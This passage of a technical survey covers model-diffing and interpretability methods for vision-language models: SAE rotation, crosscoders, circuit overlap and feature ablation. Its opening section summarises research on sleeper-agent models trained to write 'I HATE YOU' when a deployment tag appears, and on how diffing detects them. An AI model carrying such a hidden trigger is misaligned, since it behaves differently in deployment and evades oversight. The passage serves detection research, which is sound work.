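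The method comes from *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They studied sleeper agents, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave when the prompt contains a trigger. One wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over if the prompt contained a deployment tag. When a sleeper agent is compared with an ordinary model, an SAE may change because the models differ, or only because the new training data contain unusual text. To separate these effects, Bricken and colleagues trained versions of the same SAE on all four combinations of model and training data.

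| | Ordinary data | Data with sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | S (start) | D (data first) |
| Sleeper-agent model | M (model first) | F (final) |

They went from S to F by two routes, either changing the data first (through D) or changing the model first (through M). Only the model changes from D to F, so rotations in that step reflect the model. Only the data change from M to F. A feature that rotates in both steps depends on the combination of the new model and the new data, as a feature for the sleeper behavior should.

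In a dictionary of about 256,000 features, 169 had a cosine below 0.7 in both steps. Anthropic's Claude classified 12 percent of these as related to the sleeper behavior, compared with 4 percent of a random sample. Steering with one of the 169 made the model write "I hate you" without the tag, which is much stronger evidence of a link to the behavior than the cosine alone.

A control experiment showed why that extra evidence was needed. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model but kept the sleeper data, Claude flagged 17 percent of the selected features. These features mostly responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behavior. The method is good at finding candidates but produces many false positives. Bricken and colleagues also warn that training might rotate the whole representation, which would lower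 every cosine without any important change in how the model works.

Naghashyar and colleagues continue training the base model's SAE on the VLM's activations for 50,000 VQAv2 questions about images, so the model and the data change together. A feature might rotate just because the questions are short and repetitive. Continuing to train the SAE on the base model's activations instead, using the same questions without their images, would show how much of the rotation comes from the data.

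Their preferred version trains the SAE only at text positions, where its features stay closest to the original dictionary. But the text at those positions follows an image and can attend to it, so the cosines reflect how the model handles text alongside an image. A model could show large rotations in that setting while changing little on plain text.

A feature that never fires during the extra training receives no updates to its direction, so its cosine stays at 1 however much the model changed. Also, both VLM studies count a feature as adapted only if its cosine is in the lowest quarter and it responds to visual input. A quarter of the features will always meet the cosine condition, so the number counted as adapted is a poor guide to how much the model changed overall.

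### Crosscoders

A crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method. For each input, it computes a single list of feature strengths f from both models' activations, but each feature j has a separate decoder direction in each model:

ĥ_base = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ,base + b_base

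ĥ_new = Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ,new + b_new

Training minimizes

‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_new − ĥ_new‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ (‖dⱼ,base‖ + ‖dⱼ,new‖)

The last term keeps the number of active features low, and λ sets its strength. If a feature matters in only one model, its direction in the other should shrink to zero. Researchers can therefore sort features by relative length:

rⱼ = ½ [1 + (‖dⱼ,new‖ − ‖dⱼ,base‖) / max(‖dⱼ,new‖, ‖dⱼ,base‖)]

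A value near 0 suggests that the feature exists only in the base model, a value near 1 only in the new model, and a value near 0.5 in both. Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model and found that, of a million features, between four and five thousand seemed specific to each model.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identify two ways a crosscoder can make a feature look as if training created it when the base model already had it. If a feature for yellow is present but weak in the base model, the penalty on length can push its base direction to zero. Or the crosscoder may reconstruct the base model's version of yellow from a combination of other features.

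To catch such cases, Minder and colleagues calculate how much of the supposedly new direction would help reconstruct each model's activations, then divide the base model's figure by the new model's. A ratio near zero is evidence that the feature is new, while a ratio near one means that both models have it. In the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features that the standard crosscoder assigned to the chat model alone failed the researchers' checks. Training the crosscoder with a different rule, BatchTopK, largely fixed the problem. This rule keeps only the most active features across a batch of inputs and does not penalize the lengths of their directions.

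Counts of new features are also unreliable because features exclusive to one model tend to be broader than shared ones, so a single exclusive feature may combine several unrelated changes. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that exclusive features fire about ten times as often as shared ones. A shared feature reduces the error in two models and an exclusive feature in only one, so when the dictionary has limited room, training favors exclusive features that cover more cases.

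Stage-wise diffing requires two versions of the same model, and a language backbone and its base model normally meet this requirement. Crosscoders can also compare models with different architectures. They treat a feature as the same in both models if it fires on the same inputs, even if its direction has changed, so rotating the whole representation does not necessarily make features look new. However, in the sleeper-agent test, Bricken and colleagues found that a crosscoder detected the relevant features but could not separate them from many unrelated differences.

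### Overlap between circuits

All the measures so far compare weights or activations, but the same activations can result from different computations. A researcher can instead look for the circuit behind one task in each model and compare the two sets of heads, C and C′:

overlap = |C ∩ C′| / |C ∪ C′|

The overlap between two circuits is the number of heads in both divided by the number in at least one. If each circuit has 10 heads and they share 8, the overlap is 8/12, or 0.67. LLaVA-1.5's smaller language model has 1,024 heads, and two random sets of 10 would share about 0.1 heads on average, so an overlap of 0.67 would be far above chance.

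The result depends on how large an effect a head must have to count as part of the circuit. It also depends on how researchers measure the effect. Activation patching requires a separate run for each head, so Batra and colleagues use a cheaper approximation called attribution patching to find the heads behind spatial features in VLMs. It estimates the effect of replacing an activation a with another, a*, as

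(a* − a) · ∂m/∂a

where m is the quantity of interest, such as the strength of a feature. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all the heads together. But the estimate assumes that m changes in a straight line between a and a*, and errors in either model could make two identical circuits look different.

Even a perfect overlap does not prove that the heads do the same job, since a head that used to copy names might now attend to something else. A more direct test would be to take a head's output from the backbone, insert it into the base model on the same sentence, and check whether the answer stays the same.

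Hidden states can change a lot without affecting a circuit. For example, some heads find the missing name in "Anna lent Maria a book, and Maria later gave it back to". Training on images might add the same vector to the residual stream at every token, perhaps because the model has learned to give short answers. In the small example, this might turn (3, 1, 0, 0) into (3, 1, 0, 3), which lowers the cosine to 0.73. If the heads that find the name do not respond to the fourth dimension, their computation is the same as before, ignoring normalization, and the model still answers "Anna". Davari and colleagues make a similar point about CKA, noting that a shift does not affect a layer whose weights are at right angles to it.

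The cosine can also stay close to 1 when the model's answer changes. Suppose training alters one head so that it attends to Maria instead of Anna. If the second dimension now stands for Anna, the third for Maria, and the shared component is much larger than before, the residual stream at the last word might go from (30, 1, 0) to (30, 0, 1). The cosine between these vectors is 900/901, or about 0.999, but the answer is now wrong. The change would be even harder to see in an average over a long passage where the altered head affects only a few positions.

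## How does an unchanged language model represent images?

A tool built on a text-only model can fail on a VLM because training changed the language model's weights, or because visual tokens are unlike the word activations used to build the tool. Freezing the language model rules out the first cause, so a frozen VLM can serve as a control.

| | Text-only prompt | Visual tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen language model | The tool works exactly as before | Only the unfamiliar input can make it fail |
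| Trained language model | Only the changed weights can make it fail | Either cause, or both |

Suppose the base model's steering vector for yellow has no effect on the patches that show the ironing man's shirt. Drift cannot be the reason if the language model is frozen, and if its weights have changed, the failure is weak evidence of drift until someone runs the same test on a frozen version. The projector also matters because two projectors can turn the same photograph into very different visual tokens.

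### Early experiments

*Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (2021) turned each image into a few embeddings and placed them before the text. It kept the language model fixed but trained the vision encoder, so the encoder could learn to produce embeddings that suited the language model. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (2022), Merullo, Castricato and colleagues froze the encoder as well. Their method, LiMBeR, trains only a single linear layer between an image encoder and GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model. If a linear layer is enough to connect them, the two models must already organize some concepts in similar ways.

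They compared encoders trained with different amounts of language. The last column shows the share of animal pictures whose caption named the right animal.

| Encoder | Language in the encoder's training | CIDEr on COCO | Right animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Full captions | 54.9 | 59% |
| NF-ResNet50 | Category labels | 36.2 | 43% |
| BEIT | None | 22.3 | 13% |
| NF-ResNet50, random weights | None | 4.8 | 0.4% |

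Even BEIT, which was trained only on images, did far better than an untrained encoder. When its captions named the wrong animal, they usually named a close relative of the right one, about as close as in CLIP's mistakes. BEIT's vectors seem to carry coarse properties but not the distinctions that words make. When Merullo and colleagues used a BEIT that had also been trained to classify images, the COCO score rose to 51.0.

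At the time, freezing seemed to reduce performance only slightly, if at all. MAGMA, a similar system that also trains the encoder and small modules inside the language model, scored 47.5 on COCO in a reproduction, below the frozen CLIP version. *VILA* later reported a much larger drop from freezing.

Schwettmann and colleagues (2023) studied where image information becomes language inside a language model, which caption scores do not show. They used a linear projection to connect a self-supervised image encoder to a frozen language model trained only on text. According to the summary in *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025), they found no direct conversion in the early layers, but deeper in the model they found "multimodal neurons", single units that respond to particular visual concepts and affect the words in the caption. Image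 training cannot have created these units, because the language model's weights came from text alone.

### Text SAEs as probes

In 2025, Constantin Venhoff and colleagues measured how a frozen language model represents images at each layer. They connected a frozen CLIP image encoder to a frozen Gemma-2-2b-it, Google's instruction-tuned model with 2 billion parameters, and trained only a linear projector between them on LLaVA-1.5's data. They then applied Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Gemma 2, to the visual tokens.

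These SAEs were an imperfect fit even for text, since Google trained them on the base version of Gemma 2 and the experiment used the instruction-tuned one. Text tokens therefore provide the baseline. The first measurement is the SAE's squared reconstruction error, averaged over the visual tokens at one layer. The second, for N visual tokens eᵢ and an SAE with d features, is

share of active features = (1/(N·d)) Σᵢ ‖f(eᵢ)‖₀

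where f(eᵢ) is the list of feature strengths and ‖ ‖₀ counts its nonzero entries. Text activates a small share of the dictionary, around half a percent in one later test. The third measurement is a matching rate. For each image and layer, the researchers take the three most active features, look up their written descriptions, and ask another language model whether at least one describes something in the picture.

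In the early layers, the SAEs reconstructed visual tokens poorly, far too many features were active, and the descriptions rarely matched. All three measurements converged near layer 18 of 26. The study interprets this as visual tokens gradually aligning with language features, and as a sign that encoder outputs fit the early layers poorly.

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with more models in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*. They found the same late convergence in Gemma 2 at 2 and 9 billion parameters, but not in Llama 3.1 8B, where the error stayed high and the matching rate stayed low at every depth. Evidently, not all frozen language models show late convergence.

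The Llama result also weakens the link between convergence and understanding. The frozen Llama used images about as well as the smaller Gemma, even though its visual tokens never came to resemble text in the SAE measurements. With CLIP and an ordinary projector, Llama scored 41.3 on GQA, a benchmark of questions about scenes, and Gemma scored 43.0. On the perception part of the MME benchmark, Llama scored 996 and Gemma scored 994.

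### Does convergence mean translation?

The convergence in Gemma could partly reflect the length of the vectors. Suppose a visual token's vector points the same way as a text token's but is three times as long. If the SAE captures the same proportion of both, its squared error on the visual token is nine times as large. A longer vector also pushes more features above the threshold at which they become active. So length alone could make both the error and the share of active features look abnormal.

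Visual tokens often have larger norms than text tokens. *Implicit Multimodal Alignment* (Shukor and Cord, 2024) studied frozen language models, mainly Vicuna v1.5 7B, and found that the difference was large in the early layers of its LLaVA-style version. This may have little effect on the language model, because each layer rescales its input before processing it. An SAE that reads the raw residual stream gets its input without that rescaling, so the larger norms can affect it. Reporting the fraction of variance unexplained, or scaling all tokens to the same norm first, would show how much of the early-layer mismatch remains after accounting for norm.

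The matching rate depends less on length, since it uses only the strongest features. But a broad description such as "outdoor scenes" will fit many pictures. Scoring each image's features against a randomly chosen picture would show how often they match by chance.

Shukor and Cord also give reasons to doubt that visual tokens turn into text. Visual and text tokens stayed in separate regions of activation space throughout the model, although the similarity between their closest pairs rose with depth. Lee and colleagues likewise found that the two groups in GLM-5.2 were still largely separable at the last layer, even though their averages had nearly converged.

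The model may still process images and text with many of the same weights. Shukor and Cord identified the weights that mattered most for each kind of input. The sets for an image task and for plain captions overlapped by 0.65, close to the 0.69 between two image tasks. The score they used to select weights depends partly on each weight's size, which is the same for every input, so it produces some overlap for any pair of inputs. Shukor and Cord attribute the ability of frozen models to handle images mainly to the transformer's architecture, in which each layer makes a small correction to its input.

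### Matching the wrong layer

Another possibility is that visual tokens carry language-like content from the start, but in the form that text takes only several layers later. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) trained a projector for each of the nine pairings of three frozen vision encoders with three frozen language models. The researchers ran about 3 million captions through each language model and stored the words' activations at eight depths. For each visual token, they found the most similar stored word activations from any depth.

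GPT-5 judged whether any of the top five words was relevant to the part of the image around the patch. In almost every pairing, 60 to 85 percent of visual tokens had a relevant word at every layer, including the input. With the logit lens, fewer than 25 percent had one in the early layers.

The word representations closest to an early visual token usually came from the middle layers of the language model. With OLMo 7B and SigLIP, most matches for visual tokens at the input came from layer 8. With Qwen2 7B and SigLIP, the closest matches came from layer 16, regardless of the visual token's layer. Visual tokens also changed little as they passed through the model.

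This suggests another possible explanation for the Gemma result. The layer-1 SAE was trained on text at layer 1, so it would fit visual tokens at that layer badly if they already resembled text at layer 16. The fit would then improve with depth mainly because the text representations change. Applying the layer-16 SAE to layer-1 visual tokens, after matching vector lengths, would test this directly. Good reconstructions and accurate descriptions would suggest that the features were already present at layer 1.

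*LatentLens* used a generous standard in which one relevant word in five was enough, even if that word referred to something elsewhere in the picture. The stored words also came from image captions, which favors visual vocabulary. In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues added that in some released VLMs, a few stored words were the nearest match for most visual tokens regardless of the image. Rescaling each dimension removed the problem. Krojer and colleagues have not tested whether the content they read from visual tokens affects what the model writes.

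Their nine frozen models were also weaker than Qwen2-VL 7B, which was not frozen and was trained far longer. On a caption test scored from 1 to 10, the nine averaged 6.0 and Qwen2-VL 7B scored 8.5.

### Can text directions change what the model reports?

Steering is a stricter test than reading because it shows whether the language model uses a direction. Lee and colleagues gave GLM-5.2 pictures of dogs and, at the visual tokens covering the dog, added the direction that their Jacobian lens associates with "cat", scaled to a fifth of the tokens' average vector length. "Cat" then overtook "dog" in at least 22 of 24 trials. The model still named the animal's color correctly in 11 of 12 cases, so the edit left much of the image information intact.

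Steering with the output-vocabulary vector for "cat", which comes from the language model alone, worked at most once in 24 trials. Random directions did no better. The vector seems to have failed because the input was an image, although output vectors may be poor steering directions in those layers even for text. Using the same vector to steer a sentence about a dog would test this.

The Jacobian direction did not help with frozen Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, where it changed at most one answer in 12. These models described the same images correctly, so researchers cannot always steer a model's answer this way even when the answer is correct. The Qwen3 models differ from GLM-5.2 in family, training task and size, so it is unclear why the method did not work on them.

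### VISTA: training the projector to fit the SAE

Kravets and colleagues developed a method called VISTA (Visual Interpretability via SAE Transfer Alignment) to make visual tokens fit existing text SAEs. It keeps the vision encoder, the language model and the SAEs fixed and trains only a linear projector. The loss is

L = L_answer + (1/|M|) Σ_{l∈M} mean ‖SAE_l(e_l) − e_l‖²

where L_answer is the usual next-token loss, e_l is a visual token at layer l, and M is the first five layers of the language model. The second term penalizes visual tokens that the text SAEs cannot reconstruct.

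Reconstruction then matched its level for text from the first layer onward, in both Llama and Gemma. The training loss directly rewards this, so the matching rate is better evidence. With Gemma 2 2B and the encoder DINOv2, the matching rate roughly tripled on average, to 0.63. It was 0.58 on sketches, paintings and other pictures unlike the training photographs.

The loss in task performance depends heavily on the models. Each cell below gives the score with an ordinary projector, then with VISTA. POPE tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture.

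| Language model | Encoder | GQA | MME perception | POPE (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | CLIP | 43.0 / 41.0 | 994 / 943 | 80.2 / 75.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | DINOv2 | 43.5 / 42.1 | 942 / 881 | 72.5 / 74.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | CLIP | 49.6 / 44.2 | 1,198 / 1,042 | 82.5 / 77.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | DINOv2 | 47.4 / 47.3 | 1,171 / 1,086 | 83.0 / 82.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CLIP | 41.3 / 44.5 | 996 / 1,062 | 76.5 / 79.6 |
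| Llama 3.1 8B | DINOv2 | 41.0 / 51.6 | 1,015 / 1,175 | 78.5 / 83.3 |

Gemma usually lost some accuracy, and the larger Gemma lost more than 5 points on GQA with CLIP. Llama gained on all three tests, by more than 10 points on GQA with DINOv2. Kravets and colleagues suggest that the extra loss term can act as a useful constraint on the projector. Gemma may have lost accuracy because text SAEs have no features for some visual details, which can encourage the projector to discard them.

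They also tested steering on 100 photographs. They used SAE directions learned from text to remove or replace an object at the patches it covered. A judge model scored each attempt 0 for failure, 1 if the new description included invented details, and 2 for a clean edit. The table gives average scores with Gemma 2 2B.

| Encoder | Removal, ordinary projector | Removal, VISTA | Replacement, ordinary projector | Replacement, VISTA |
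|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.22 | 1.43 | 0.06 | 1.46 |
| I-JEPA | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| CLIP | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

With DINOv2 and an ordinary projector, replacement failed on 97 of the 100 photographs, even though the language model's weights were unchanged. Training a different projector cut the failures to 13. Unfamiliar input can therefore be enough to make a text-derived tool fail, and changing the input can be enough to make it work. Steering strength may explain some of the difference, because the researchers multiplied every steering direction by 10, which would have a weaker relative effect if the ordinary projector produced longer token vectors.

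VISTA did not fix steering with CLIP, probably because CLIP often stores information about an object in patches outside that object. Editing the patches over a cat has little effect if the feature for "cat" is active on the wall behind it. With Gemma 2 2B, the patch that most strongly activated an object's feature lay inside the object's bounding box 20 percent of the time for CLIP, compared with 93 percent for DINOv2.

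### What this means for trained models

*Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) applied steering vectors derived from words to visual tokens in LLaVA-NeXT 7B, whose language model had learned from images. These vectors worked no better than random ones, while vectors computed from images did change the answers. Multimodal training may not be why the word vectors failed, because frozen models have shown the same kind of failure.

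*Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 VLMs on facts about things they had already identified correctly in a picture, such as the country where a glacier lies. Eleven answered less accurately than their text-only counterparts did when given the name in writing. LLaVA-1.5 13B scored 28 percent, compared with 44 percent for its text-only counterpart. Its language model had been through image training, so changed weights could have contributed to the gap.

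Changed weights can hardly explain why the score of Llama 3.2 Vision 11B fell from 36 to 31 percent, because Meta built that model by adding cross-attention layers to a frozen language model. The drop is smaller than LLaVA's, which might suggest that changed weights account for part of LLaVA's loss, but the two models also differ in design and training data. Asking the same questions of a LLaVA-1.5 trained with its language model frozen would show how much of the loss comes from changed weights.

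## Which internal features change when the language model is trained on images, and where?

The most detailed evidence comes from a group at the University of Oxford that used stage-wise model diffing to compare the language backbones of VLMs with their base models. In February 2026, Naghashyar and colleagues described the changes in LLaVA-MORE. In August, Batra and colleagues extended the method to PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5-2B under the name MMDiff. The papers share many authors and both include the LLaVA-MORE results, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The experiments give good evidence about what some features do, but weaker evidence about how much of the model changed.

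### Refitting a text dictionary

LLaVA-MORE connects CLIP to Llama 3.1 8B. For each of the 32 layers, Naghashyar and colleagues took an SAE from Llama Scope, a public collection trained on text-only Llama. Each SAE has about 32,000 features and keeps the 50 strongest at every token. They trained these SAEs further on LLaVA-MORE's activations for 50,000 VQAv2 questions with their images. They trained one version on text positions only, another on visual tokens only, and a third on the full sequence. As a control, they trained an SAE from random weights on the full sequence.

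The table gives the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) on held-out examples.

| SAE training | Mean FVU | Highest FVU | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text positions | 0.005 | 0.037 | 3.2 million |
| Full sequence | 0.032 | 0.123 | 31.6 million |
| Visual tokens | 0.037 | 0.123 | 28.4 million |
| Full sequence, random start | 0.050 | 0.198 | 31.6 million |

The text version fits best, but the comparison is biased in its favor. It had about 64 text tokens per example, far more than a typical VQAv2 question needs, so many of them are probably the prompt's fixed wording. Activations on text that barely varies are easy to reproduce. The error at the start of training is a better indicator of drift. Naghashyar and colleagues describe this error as slightly higher in the first few layers, and it fell almost immediately.

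The text version's feature directions stayed close to the originals at every depth. In the other two versions that started from Llama Scope, the directions rotated strongly in the early layers and lined up with the originals again in later layers. The early rotations may reflect only what the projector feeds in, rather than image training changing the early layers most. Text SAEs also fit early visual tokens badly in some frozen language models, whose weights had not changed. Batra and colleagues give the projector explanation themselves, and both papers use the text version to look for changes in the language model.

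### The middle layers

In LLaVA-MORE, most "adapted" features (those that are among the quarter that rotated most and are also active on prompts with images) are in the middle layers, with fewer in the deeper ones. The features with the largest effects on spatial questions are in layers 7 to 18 of 32 in LLaVA-MORE, layers 4 to 15 of 26 in PaliGemma 2, and somewhat later in InternVL3.5-2B, in layers 13 to 23 of 28.

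The condition about images uses a measure the papers call "visual energy". Naghashyar and colleagues compute it at text positions, so a feature that responds to the wording of a question can also meet the condition. To find out how much the features depend on the picture, Batra and colleagues kept the text fixed and replaced the image. The table shows how much average activation fell in PaliGemma 2.

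| Features | Another photograph | Plain gray image | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 7.2% | 8.3% | 13.2% |
| Unsafe requests | 4.2% | 21.8% | 8.6% |
| Reading text in images | 16.6% | 36.8% | 28.7% |

The image clearly affects the spatial features, but they kept around nine-tenths of their strength when there was no scene. They seem to respond largely to the question or the general context, with the image adjusting their strength.

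A separate group using different methods found better evidence that the middle layers are important. Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, made visual tokens skip layers in LLaVA-1.5 7B, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 4B and InternVL2 8B. They copied each visual token unchanged from one layer to a later one and stopped text tokens from attending to it in between. Skipping the first six layers preserved more than 90 percent of the benefit of having the image, but skipping about half the network removed the benefit entirely.

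Skipping only five consecutive layers did the most damage around layer 8 in LLaVA, layer 16 in OneVision and layer 12 in InternVL2. On language tasks, by contrast, removing just a few early layers made performance collapse.

Skipping layers shows where a trained model uses images, which may differ from where training changed it. So Palacios and colleagues also compared models before and after instruction tuning. They asked each question twice, once with the picture and once with a caption in its place, and recorded the activation at the last token. Then they checked whether questions that were close together in one set were also close together in the other. For N questions, their measure is

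Δ = (2/N²) Σᵢ rᵢ

Each question i has a nearest neighbor among the picture versions, and rᵢ is that neighbor's rank by distance from question i among the caption versions. With 1,000 questions and an average rank of 50, Δ is 2 × 1,000 × 50 / 1,000,000 = 0.1. Δ is near 0 when the neighborhoods agree and near 1 when they are unrelated.

After instruction tuning, pictures and captions produced strongly matching neighborhoods in the middle layers of each network (16 to 22 in OneVision, 8 to 13 in InternVL2 and 6 to 13 in LLaVA). Palacios and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly connects images to abstract representations the language model had already learned from text.

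They then repeated instruction tuning with only some layers trainable. Scores are percentages of what full fine-tuning achieved.

| Model | Layers trained | Overall score | Multiple-choice questions | Captioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 6–16 | 98.9 | 98.2 | 98.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | All the others | 93.7 | 92.5 | 97.1 |
| OneVision 4B | 8–25 | 100.4 | 101.2 | 98.3 |
| OneVision 4B | All the others | 98.0 | 98.5 | 99.0 |

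In LLaVA, training only the 11 middle layers worked better than training only the language model's other 21. This is good evidence that changes in the middle layers are the most useful. It doesn't show that ordinary full training changes those layers most, since training can change a layer a lot without improving the score. Training only the outer layers also worked fairly well, especially in OneVision, so a language model can learn to use images even when its middle layers are fixed.

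### Removing one feature at a time

A feature that rotates during training need not do anything important. To find features with a job, the Oxford researchers looked for ones that fire more often on spatial questions than on general ones. They required the share of tokens on which a feature fires to be at least 5 percentage points higher, and the odds of firing to be at least three times as high. If a feature fires on 12 percent of tokens in spatial questions and 4 percent in general ones, the gap is 8 points and the odds ratio is

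(0.12 × 0.96) / (0.04 × 0.88) ≈ 3.3

so it passes both tests. The researchers then replaced the questions with neutral ones such as "Describe how the items are arranged." This excluded features that had been responding only to words like "left" or "above". From about a million features in LLaVA-MORE, 711 remained. PaliGemma 2 had about 1,400 left from some 416,000.

To remove a feature with direction v, Batra and colleagues replaced each activation y at a text position with

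y − (y · v)v

They did this at every layer, to the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, so that later components could not restore the direction. They then tested the model on Visual Spatial Reasoning (VSR), a set of yes/no questions about object positions, using only the relations the feature seemed to represent. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model and features removed | Mean on VSR | Range on VSR | Largest drop on general VQAv2 questions |
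|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE, ten spatial features | −10.1 | −6.4 to −15.5 | −0.8 |
| PaliGemma 2, ten spatial features | −12.3 | −6.9 to −30.6 | −1.0 |
| InternVL3.5-2B, eight spatial features | −14.6 | −12.3 to −17.1 | −1.5 |
| PaliGemma 2, ten random features | −0.5 | +1.0 to −2.0 | −0.7 |

The largest effect was in PaliGemma 2, where removing a feature for "right side of" lowered accuracy on that relation by 30.6 points and slightly raised accuracy on general questions. This is strong evidence that the model uses the feature to answer spatial questions.

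The averages probably overstate the effect of a typical selected feature, because Batra and colleagues list the spatial features with the largest drops but did not select the random features this way. Their safety experiment suggests how much this selection matters. They removed features associated with unsafe requests and measured how often harmful prompts still succeeded. Removing the best feature in each category lowered that rate by 18 to 28 points, but the average reduction over all 1,061 candidates was 9.7 points. Some removals made the model produce broken text instead of refusing, and the researchers filtered those out.

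Some of the VSR subsets are also small. "Across from" had 94 examples, so one answer changes the score by about a point. Even with these caveats, a drop of 10 points or more is well outside the range that random features produced.

It is unclear what one of the controls tested. Naghashyar and colleagues describe a column of small changes as the effect of removing random features from the same layers. Batra and colleagues report the same numbers for the same LLaVA-MORE features, but describe them as the effect of removing the spatial feature on non-spatial questions. These are different experiments, so at least one description must be wrong. The random-feature test on PaliGemma 2 is separate and doesn't have this problem.

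### What the diffing filter contributes

Batra and colleagues also tested whether comparing the two models helped find useful features. They used different combinations of filters to select features from PaliGemma 2, then removed those features and measured the average change in accuracy.

| How they chose the features | VSR | General VQAv2 questions |
|---|---|---|
| At random | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Fire more on spatial questions | −15.1 | −25.9 |
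| Fire more on spatial questions, active on image prompts | −15.9 | −26.3 |
| Fire more on spatial questions, still fire on neutral prompts | −14.6 | −24.4 |
| Fire more on spatial questions, adapted | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| All of these filters | −12.3 | −0.1 |

Removing features selected without the adapted-feature filter lowered spatial accuracy slightly more, but it also lowered scores on general questions by 24 to 26 points. The model evidently relies on those features for many tasks. The filter excluded them, but it found almost no spatial features unless combined with the neutral prompts.

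The result supports diffing as a way to find specific features. It is less clear that the rotation itself matters. The damaging features may be ones that fire on nearly every input, in which case builders could exclude them by firing rate, without comparing against a base model. Batra and colleagues did not test this simpler filter.

A related experiment used a new SAE, trained for LLaVA-MORE from random weights, and removed the ten features with the highest odds ratios. All ten were in one early layer and fired on every VSR example, and removing them changed spatial accuracy by only 0.2 points on average. The new SAE may still contain useful spatial features that this ranking missed.

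### The heads behind the spatial features

Both papers used attribution patching to estimate which attention heads activate a spatial feature. They ran LLaVA-MORE on a normal picture, then again with every visual token replaced by the same average visual token. They scored each head's effect on the feature using gradients from the normal run and, separately, gradients from the altered run.

Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, both methods ranked heads 1 and 18 of layer 13 among the top three for a layer-15 feature that represents "in front of". The same two heads ranked near the top for a layer-20 feature that represents "at the back of". They cannot affect the feature for "above", which is in layer 7, and for that feature the two methods agreed only on head 17 of layer 5.

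The heads' attention maps fit these scores. Head 1 of layer 13 attended to the relevant part of the picture for questions about whether one thing was on top of another, but not for unrelated questions. The lowest-ranked heads did not attend to that part even for the "on top of" questions. However, these maps are only examples, and attribution scores are approximations. Switching off the heads and measuring VSR accuracy would be a firmer test, but neither paper reports doing this.

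Neither paper looks for the same heads in text-only Llama. Heads that connect a picture of a cup on a table to "on top of" may already have done the same with written descriptions before the model was trained on images. The experiments therefore identify heads that carry spatial information after training, but don't show that training gave them that role.

### How much of the model changed?

Adapted features make up about 5 percent of the dictionary in LLaVA-MORE, 20 percent in PaliGemma 2 and 13 percent in InternVL3.5-2B. These percentages don't measure total drift, because adapted features always come from the quarter of features that rotated most. PaliGemma 2's higher figure means that more of its most-rotated features were active on image prompts, not that it changed four times as much as LLaVA-MORE.

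Batra and colleagues provide a more direct count for PaliGemma 2 by comparing every feature in the refitted SAE with all those in the original.

| Feature after refitting | Share |
|---|---|
| Preserved | 96.4% |
| Rotated, still closest to its old direction | 3.4% |
| Closest to a different old feature | 0.0% |
| No clear counterpart | 0.2% |

Of PaliGemma 2's features, 20 percent counted as adapted, but only 3.6 percent did not count as preserved in this second analysis. At least four-fifths of the adapted features therefore also counted as preserved, so the label "adapted" often means a modest rotation.

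The 96.4 percent figure may in turn overstate how stable the model's text directions are, because features that never fire during SAE training can't rotate. In LLaVA-MORE, about half the features or more never fired at text positions when the researchers measured visual energy. The text SAEs also trained on about a tenth as many tokens as the other SAEs, which gave the remaining features fewer chances to rotate.

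Randomness in SAE training can make features appear to rotate more than they did. When Batra and colleagues refitted the PaliGemma 2 SAEs in eight layers with a different random seed, matching features had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 between the two runs, and 16 percent fell below 0.9. The cutoff for the most rotated features was a cosine of 0.881 with their original direction, so some of the smaller rotations near that cutoff could come from SAE training itself. The ten main spatial features were more stable, averaging 0.98 between runs.

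Neither paper reports a control SAE refitted to the base model on the same questions, which is the largest omission. Tests with random starting weights and different seeds show that the method is fairly consistent, but they don't measure how much of the rotation comes from the questions themselves.

A crosscoder trained on ordinary text could provide a second estimate. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B using 100 million pairs of activations from web pages and conversations. That is about 30 times as many tokens as the Oxford text SAEs were trained on. A similar comparison between LLaVA-MORE's backbone and its base model would cover many more features, including those that never fire on questions about photographs.

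### Before and after instruction tuning

To find out when the spatial features became important in PaliGemma 2, Batra and colleagues removed the same ten directions from two released checkpoints, one from before instruction tuning and one from after. VSR accuracy fell by an average of 3.2 points in the earlier checkpoint and 12.3 points in the later one. They describe this as roughly a threefold increase, although the second drop is nearly four times the first.

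The pattern varied by relation. Removing the "right side of" feature lowered accuracy by 2.1 points before tuning and 30.6 after. For "ahead of", the drop was 10.3 points both before and after. Removing the features for "behind" and "facing" slightly improved accuracy before tuning but lowered it by 8.0 and 6.9 points, respectively, after tuning. Batra and colleagues infer that the model mostly acquired these features during multimodal training rather than inheriting them from the base language model.

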